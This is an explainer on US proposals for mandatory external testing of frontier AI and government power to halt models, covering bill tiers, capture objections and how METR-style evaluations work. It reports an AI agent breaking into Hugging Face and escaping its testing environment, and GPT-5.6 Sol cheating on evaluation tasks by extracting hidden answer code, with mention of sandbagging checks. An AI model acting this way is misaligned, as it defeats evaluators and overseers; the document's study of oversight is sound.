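# Mandatory external testing and government power to halt frontier AI, and how to judge companies' support for them

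## From voluntary testing to proposals for binding rules

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and usually base it on computing power. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, covers foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The company that trains a frontier model is its developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five.

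In the United States, frontier AI developers have so far largely decided for themselves how to test their models and what to do about the results. Governments are now considering whether to require external testing, by people who do not work for the developer, and whether to let a public authority stop the development, release or internal use of a dangerous model. Both proposals aim to address catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a foreseeable, material risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model helping someone to build or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

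### The stages of a model's life

Developers first pretrain a model on huge quantities of text and other data. Pretraining can occupy a very large cluster of chips for months, and it adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. The developer can test saved copies along the way. Before the training run starts, there is no model to test, so any assessment must rely on forecasts based on earlier models and on the state of the company's security.

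The developer then usually starts using the model internally, for ordinary office tasks and also for writing code and running experiments for the next model. It may release the model later, either by giving users access through servers it controls, where it can monitor use and withdraw access, or by publishing the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can download and alter the model, and no later order can retrieve the copies.

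An AI model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models (a system that carries out a long series of actions with little supervision) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The incident did more than any other that year to push AI safety up the congressional agenda. Two days after the disclosure, two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a shutdown. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, so on a plain reading it might not cover the breach that prompted it.

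A developer can stop at any of these points, and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has recently provided a voluntary example of each. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and it plans to try waiting 14 days after a model finishes training before using it in research on its successors, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Earlier in the year it held back a finished model, Mythos, because of cybersecurity risks. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, took that decision as a reminder of how much depends on the discretion of a few executives.

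### How the voluntary system works

A developer tests its own model, usually against a safety framework, its written rules for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. It may then invite outsiders to test the model. The main government tester in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. The best-known tester outside government is METR, a nonprofit research organisation. OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to models before release, and developers whose models it studies give it computing credits.

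Hatheway objects that these arrangements lack independence. CAISI describes itself as industry's main point of contact in government, and researchers who have no relationship with a developer often cannot get full access to its models. The criticism is fair, but some of her own evidence also shows why a law would not fix the problem quickly. A law can compel developers to give outside evaluators access, but it cannot by itself supply competent evaluators. Nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, and most of the people able to evaluate a frontier system work for the companies that build them.

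Formally, the developer hears the findings and decides alone whether to proceed. This may no longer be true in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a Senate bill that would require federal approval before release as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If this is right, some developers already wait for informal approval from the White House, without the published standards or the route to a court that a statute could provide.

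### Disclosure, testing, approval and halting

Four different powers tend to go by the single name of "oversight", and a law can contain one of them without the others.

Disclosure rules require a developer to give information to the public or the government. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine the model. Illinois will add an annual compliance audit from 2028, in which an outsider checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Judging whether the framework itself is good enough requires a separate adequacy assessment.

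In external testing, outsiders examine the model itself or its safeguards. Such testing can be mandatory without delaying a model's release. The Institute for Security and Technology analysed one such framework, centred on a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. Under that framework, CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

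When a model needs approval before release, a regulator that doesn't respond blocks the release instead of allowing it. The MONITOR Act, the Senate bill mentioned above, would require such approval. So would the National AI Charter Act, a framework from Rep. Pramila Jayapal modeled partly on the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her framework would require high-risk systems to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities. Requiring approval delays every model, safe or not, because each has to wait for review.

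A halt order leaves the developer free to proceed until the government intervenes, and the government has to give reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. This power can cover a model in training or internal use, which a release licence alone would not. Officials need information about a model to make such a finding, so the more ambitious bills combine a halting power with a testing regime.

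The distinction also matters when reading public statements, because supporting "mandatory testing" does not mean taking a position on who may stop a model.

### Why binding rules came onto the agenda in 2026

The Hugging Face breach gave supporters of legislation a concrete example of damage outside the laboratory. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Rep. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited a system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. The bill itself grew out of a draft from June, before the breach. When three House members outlined another bill in November, Rep. Sara Jacobs complained of companies that write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*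 (2026).

Pressure also came from inside the industry. In a July statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can research and develop their own successors. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours.

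The White House responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord consists largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves open the possibility of later regulation. Trump called the approach "self-policing". The White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses this deadline would be breaking its promise but not the law.

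On 30 November, with no new statute in sight, several company leaders spoke again on the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for legislation:

- risk assessments, which would extend to training and internal use as well as release;
- mandatory testing and auditing, by government agencies or licensed third parties;
- embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a developer with access close to that of staff;
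- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to help build the next one;
- a link between the growth of capabilities and the progress of safeguards, with authority to block training or deployment where safeguards fall behind.

*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) collected the other statements. They proposed less than Amodei did or were vaguer, and none spelled out a government power to block a particular model. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on human control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, said in an interview that week that there was no way forward without regulation.

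Both David Sacks and Rep. Greg Casar opposed Amodei's plan. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports Casar's position alongside Amodei's view that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

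### The position in early December 2026

Congress has passed no law that requires external testing of frontier models or lets an official halt one. Several states have gone further. Tam, in *United States*, lists California's law, in effect since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027; the Illinois audits; and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. The European Union has begun enforcing its AI Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

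The main federal proposals differ most in who tests a model and who may stop it. Three would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department. Two of those would leave testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. The table also draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) for the proposed ban, on LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) for that bill's progress, and on Targeted News Service for the date of the MONITOR Act.

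| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Independent verification organisations, for the largest developers | Secretary of Commerce | In House committees since 23 July; Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, without Obernolte |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Secretary of Commerce | Outline on 19 November, then a discussion draft |
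| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, whose approval a release would need | Announced 3 December |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Nobody; Lieu is drafting a separate testing bill | Department of Homeland Security | In House committee since 23 July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | No tester named | Congress itself, through a ban and a pause in the statute | Introduced in September |
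| National AI Charter Act | Jayapal (D) | Government testing facilities | Federal authorities, through charters and approval before release | Framework of 1 October, not introduced |

Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act, which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process for testing and verifying models.

Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress after winning at least 259 House seats to 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44 in the November midterms (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants his bill enacted before then.

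The new Democratic majorities are large but too small to pass a contested bill on their own. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so a bill with every Democrat behind it needs four Republicans, which he thinks is attainable. Trump opposes binding rules and can veto them. An override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which on the November results means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin expects a strong standalone bill to struggle to get that many votes. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and perhaps kill switches. AP found no consensus on which core ideas could reach a final text, or on whether federal rules should override state rules.

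Under the SAFE AI Act, the power to issue emergency halt orders would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the act in the spring of 2027, developers would not face most of its requirements until the autumn of 2028.

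## Which developers are covered, and whether the rules favour the largest

Under the FRONTIER Act, a computing-power threshold determines whether a model counts as a frontier model. Revenue and spending thresholds then determine how many duties its developer has. The July text is still the only complete version. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had outlined her revision but not released it in full.

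### The computing threshold and the three tiers

The July text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, sets the computing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, meaning single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second in practice, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments, though newer chips lower the cost.

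The count includes later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning and other substantial modification, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. The wording is less clear about a company that adapts someone else's frontier model for its own customers. A small firm could become a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning if the original training run counts towards its total, but it would stay outside the bill if only its own computing counts. The bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" a frontier model with the required computing power. This fits the second reading better, but the drafters could remove the doubt with one sentence.

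| Tier | Money test, over the past 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; a report to the government within 72 hours of a critical safety incident |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | A published safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular reports on risks from internal use |
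| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing adequacy assessment by an independent verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

Each tier adds duties to those of the tier below, so a very large developer has all of them. A halt order can apply to a frontier developer of any size. The sums used to set a developer's tier include its affiliates, so a big technology company can't avoid the upper tiers by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

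A developer enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A lab that had spent $20 billion of its investors' money without selling anything would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, however capable its models were. This is strange because the bill also covers internal use, and a company with no product can still run a dangerous model on its own servers.

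The July bill added the top tier. In the June discussion draft, ArcaMax reported, a developer counted as large if its gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have required every large developer to retain a licensed verifier. The July bill limits that duty to very large developers and leaves other large developers with the compliance audit.

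### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Developers would write their safety frameworks about catastrophic risk, verifiers would judge the safeguards against it, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue a final halt order only after finding that such a risk was imminent. The definition of catastrophic risk therefore limits the bill's reach as much as the tiers do.

The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill narrows two of the causes. A model's help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available. The crimes that count when a model commits them without meaningful human oversight are murder, assault, extortion and theft.

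The bill excludes risk from information that anyone can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same advice. The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use, and harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

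Under the single-incident rule, a model that acted on its own and stole $110,000 from each of ten thousand people, in unconnected thefts, would cause $1.1 billion in losses but arguably no catastrophe in the bill's sense. The list of causes also omits automated AI research, although it was the main concern of the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

The incidents leading developers recently disclosed caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). OpenAI would probably still have had to report the Hugging Face breach, because the bill has a separate category of critical safety incidents that includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whatever the damage. Anthropic has since shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. The draft uses the same two sums but lists fewer causes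 for blocking a model: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

### How Anthropic's thresholds differ

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) would cover a developer whose models need more than 10²⁵ operations to train and which either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework has only one tier, and every developer in it must engage an independent evaluator.

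The computing threshold in Anthropic's framework is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, and a developer has to meet only one of the framework's financial tests. The framework is stricter than the Act for some developers and looser for others. A lab that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing would need an outside evaluator under Anthropic's framework but would fall in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. Anthropic's framework would not cover a developer that has a frontier model, spends $400 million a year and earns $100 million. The FRONTIER Act would class that developer as large, because it spends $1.2 billion and earns $300 million over three years, and would require it to publish a framework of its own and pay for an audit.

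Anthropic's earlier plan, which was limited to transparency, set the cut-off at around $100 million in annual revenue, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its current figure of $500 million matches California's law. Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate, combined the same figure with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

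### Why a computing threshold ages

Computing power is a convenient test because a developer can calculate it before training begins and an official can check it against records. But it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power every year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much computing a model needed to reach a given score at predicting text. The amount halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly five to fourteen months. If a capability needs C operations today and the halving time is h months, it needs C × 2^(−t/h) after t months. With h at eight, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.3 ×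 10²⁵ in two years, with a range of about 4 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ across the interval. On the central estimate, a developer could match today's threshold model with a tenth of the computing after some 27 months, with an interval of about 17 months to nearly four years.

Even this range understates the uncertainty. The data stop in 2023, predicting text is not the same as designing a pathogen, and the estimate leaves out much of what developers now gain from training after pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. They concluded that much of the progress appears only at large scale and that small models have improved far more slowly than people had assumed. If they are right, small labs will catch up more slowly than a halving time of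 eight months suggests. Even so, a fixed threshold will clearly miss more and more models of a kind that it would catch today.

The FRONTIER Act gives the regulator no way to correct this. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would write the detailed rules, may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but may not lower them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also notes this restriction. Under the bill, the official must set each threshold where it will catch the models that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the computing threshold, because more ordinary models will pass 10²⁶ operations, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, which only Congress could do.

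One argument for the one-way rule is that it assures small developers that an ambitious regulator won't gradually extend the law to them, something critics of such laws fear. The drawback is that the law becomes weaker unless Congress updates it. Anthropic's framework would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and it suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense in time. Such a threshold would track the danger more closely, but a developer can't know whether its model has a dangerous capability until someone has tested it, so many more companies would have to test their models just to learn whether the law applied to them.

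### The capture objection

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs lawyers, a safety framework, secure facilities for auditors and staff to answer their questions however many customers it has. In his response to Amodei's November plan, Sacks said that "big labs can absorb" these costs, "especially when their product is a single model family". He added, in the post that VandeHei and Allen quote, that the approach does not work for the many small custom models now spreading through businesses. A developer with one family of models can spread the cost of an evaluation over all its customers, but a company such as Cohere, a Canadian developer that builds models for businesses, might have to pay again for each version if the rules applied to every model.

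Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) compares audits with product liability. Damages grow with the harm a company's products cause, so liability would weigh most on the biggest developers. An audit is a fixed cost, which is harder for a start-up to absorb than for a large company. The article notes that Amodei asked for audits in his September essay but did not mention liability. It also recalls that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to license American airlines, never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

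Delay may hurt small companies more than fees do. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks calls the idea of a federal AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers, and predicts long queues. The conservative newsletter amuse on X contrasts a rich company, which can keep a scarce assessor on retainer and wait, with a lab of 12 engineers that has a better training run but can't afford the delay. If such labs fail, the public will never know what they would have built. Miller, in *Anthropic Armageddon*, expects the next breakthroughs to come from small, unencumbered developers more often than from the established labs.

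According to amuse on X, Vice President JD Vance accepted in September that AI carries real risks and said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", but he was uneasy that the frontier companies were the ones asking for rules. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* goes further, arguing that limits on the pace of development would create a cartel of incumbents.

The argument about costs doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A company could ask for regulation in good faith and still gain from it, because the rules would burden its rivals more.

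### What the tiers change

Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of duties costs a developer $10 million a year. That would be 20 per cent of the budget of a start-up that spends $50 million a year on AI, but 0.1 per cent for a developer that spends $10 billion. Sacks would be right about a law that imposed the full set on both.

The same $10 million could be split along the FRONTIER Act's tiers, with $0.5 million for the reports every frontier developer must file, $3.5 million for the safety framework and the compliance audit, and $6 million for the licensed verifier.

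| Developer | Yearly AI spending | Share of spending if every duty applied to everyone | Share under the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with models below 10²⁶ operations | $50 million | 20% | 0 |
| Frontier developer in the lowest tier | $200 million | 5% | 0.25% |
| Large developer | $400 million | 2.5% | 1% |
| Very large developer | $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The sponsors' main reply is that start-ups would pay nothing. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says that the bill covers only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and leaves start-ups alone. amuse on X largely concedes this and objects instead to the likely shortage of licensed assessors.

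The tiers also address most of Sacks's point about custom models. A small model that a company trains from scratch for one client will rarely come near 10²⁶ operations. The audit and the adequacy assessment cover the developer and its framework, so the developer does not have to buy a separate one for each model. But a developer must publish a report for every new or substantially modified frontier model. A company that adapted its own frontier model for a hundred clients might have to publish a hundred reports, depending on how the Under Secretary defines a substantial modification.

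The FRONTIER Act does not require a verifier's approval before a model is released, so a queue for assessments would not delay the release. The MONITOR Act and Jayapal's charters would require approval, so the comparison with the DMV is much stronger against them.

The objection still partly applies to developers in the middle of the table. The large developer pays ten times as large a share of its spending as the very large one, and its bill rises eightfold when it leaves the lowest tier. Companies in this position are the most likely to challenge the leaders. Paying one per cent of their spending is unlikely to ruin them, but it is a real disadvantage, and the true cost could be higher than in this example.

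The penalties also favour the largest developers. For most violations the bill sets a maximum of $1 million a day, whatever the developer's size. A 30-day violation could cost up to $30 million, which is 7.5 per cent of a year's spending for the large developer in the table and 0.3 per cent for the very large one. Anthropic's framework would scale penalties with global revenue, and Congress could easily do the same.

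Limits on pace have to be considered separately from compliance costs, because they mainly affect how far ahead the leading companies are. In an August post, Amodei argued that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, by requiring more rigorous tests and a slower pace for the best models but not for developers who are catching up. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces a September post in which Sacks accuses the leaders of wanting their favoured evaluators to police competitors who aren't at the frontier. The two men are describing different laws, and which of them is right will depend on whether the limit applies only to the leaders, which would narrow their lead, or to every developer, which would preserve it.

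### What regulation has done to concentration elsewhere

The best-studied recent test of whether rules favour the largest companies is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and applies to companies of almost every size that handle personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, analytics and similar services. One week after the law took effect, websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

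Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. The findings rest mainly on a comparison over time, so other changes in the store may account for part of the fall. The loss of many apps also does not by itself show that the biggest apps gained.

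These results support the mechanism Sacks describes. They apply less directly to the FRONTIER Act, because the GDPR imposes most of its duties on small firms as well as large ones and the websites in the first study could switch suppliers quickly. Similar effects might follow if Congress dropped the tiers.

Exempting smaller companies from a rule can give them a reason to stay below the threshold. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to have auditors examine their internal financial controls, but for years regulators exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some of the exempt companies stayed small to keep the exemption, by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders than comparable firms. A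 frontier developer is unlikely to forgo billions in computing to save a few million on a verifier, but it could stop a training run at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and escape the FRONTIER Act entirely while losing very little capability.

### Dangerous models from small developers

The tiers spare small companies on the assumption that danger grows with the size of the developer. VandeHei and Allen answer Sacks's argument with safety advocates' long-standing warnings about smaller models, particularly those that anyone can download and alter. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would create no duties for its developer, and the Secretary of Commerce could not halt it under the bill's ordinary definition even after discovering that it was dangerous. The bill also covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised model for designing proteins would fall outside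 it however much computing went into its training.

This gap in coverage widens as smaller developers catch up. Townhall puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If other followers are anywhere near as close, a company in the lowest tier, which needs no outside auditor, could soon have a capability for which a very large developer must use a licensed verifier this year.

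Extending audits to small developers would close the gap, but the capture objection would then apply in full. Congress could avoid some of this conflict by deciding separately who must be tested and who pays. A short, publicly funded screening test for any model that showed signs of a listed danger would take a small developer some time but little money, and only the models that failed it would need a full assessment. Anthropic's framework proposes public or pooled funding for evaluators, though mainly to keep them independent. The FRONTIER Act leaves large developers to pay for their own audits and requires no testing below its computing threshold.

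## How an external test works and what it can establish

Any law that requires external testing depends on what outsiders can find out about a model. In June 2026 METR published an unusually frank account of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The account shows how such a test proceeds and how it can fail to give a clear answer.

### One test from start to finish

An evaluator first chooses a specific risk, because nobody can test a model for safety in general. For Sol, the risk was loss of control, and METR (2026) considered whether the model could fully automate AI research and development and whether it had reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

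OpenAI then gave METR remote access to the final model and to a version without its guardrails. METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its agent software and updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR risk assessment.

The tasks came from METR's standard suite. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the suite as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. A model on its own only produces text, so the evaluator connects it to a harness, software that lets it run code, read the result and try again. A poor harness can make a capable model look weak, so evaluators try to draw out the model's full ability with good tools, clear instructions and enough time. They also remove the safeguards, because a model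 that refuses a task might still be able to do it.

METR sums up the results as a 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length means how long a skilled person needs, and METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run without stopping, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

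Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
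| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure understates a model's ability if it could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with skill it may not have. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. For example, a law that imposed extra duties above 40 hours would have exempted Sol under METR's usual method but applied to it under the other two.

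METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below the Critical level. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert judgement that rests partly on the company's own evidence, and the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

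METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account of the evaluation. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential material, and it says their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

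The FRONTIER Act would change this step. Under the July text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would also have to publish it with a summary, redacting only on listed grounds such as trade secrets and security.

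The last step is the decision, which currently belongs to the developer, and the public record suggests that test results often have little visible effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings of significant risk (86 per cent), the company had not publicly documented a specific, proportionate response and credited it to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, so this figure probably overstates their inaction, but outsiders have no way to check. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The FRONTIER Act would at least require a written response. It would not itself oblige the developer to adopt a verifier's recommendations, but it would require the regulator to write rules on when corrective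 action is mandatory.

### What each level of access adds

Anyone can test a public product or a model with published weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. Such a test comes too late to influence the release.

Access before release solves that problem, and a version without safeguards shows abilities that refusals would otherwise hide. The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review that reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR determine that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.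 Such answers are useful but weaker evidence than records, because an evaluator who has only the answers must take the company's word.

Assessors most need internal records and access to staff when they judge a company's internal use of AI, where the danger depends on how the company supervises its AI agents as well as on what any one model can do. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, using capability tests, evidence from real-world use and information requested from the company. After the first such exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public. METR has also gone beyond remote access. Its *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic, with access to internal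 systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted materials, records, personnel and systems, and to any other information reasonably necessary. The bill does not mention access to a version of the model without safeguards or to the model's written reasoning. The general wording probably covers both, but the regulator could prevent a dispute by naming them. Any security rules the developer imposed would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report, so officials would know what it could not examine.

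### Tests of capability, safeguards and conduct

A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, a task that would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It was the first model to finish. Three successes are enough to prove the ability, but ten attempts are too few to show precisely how reliable it is. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

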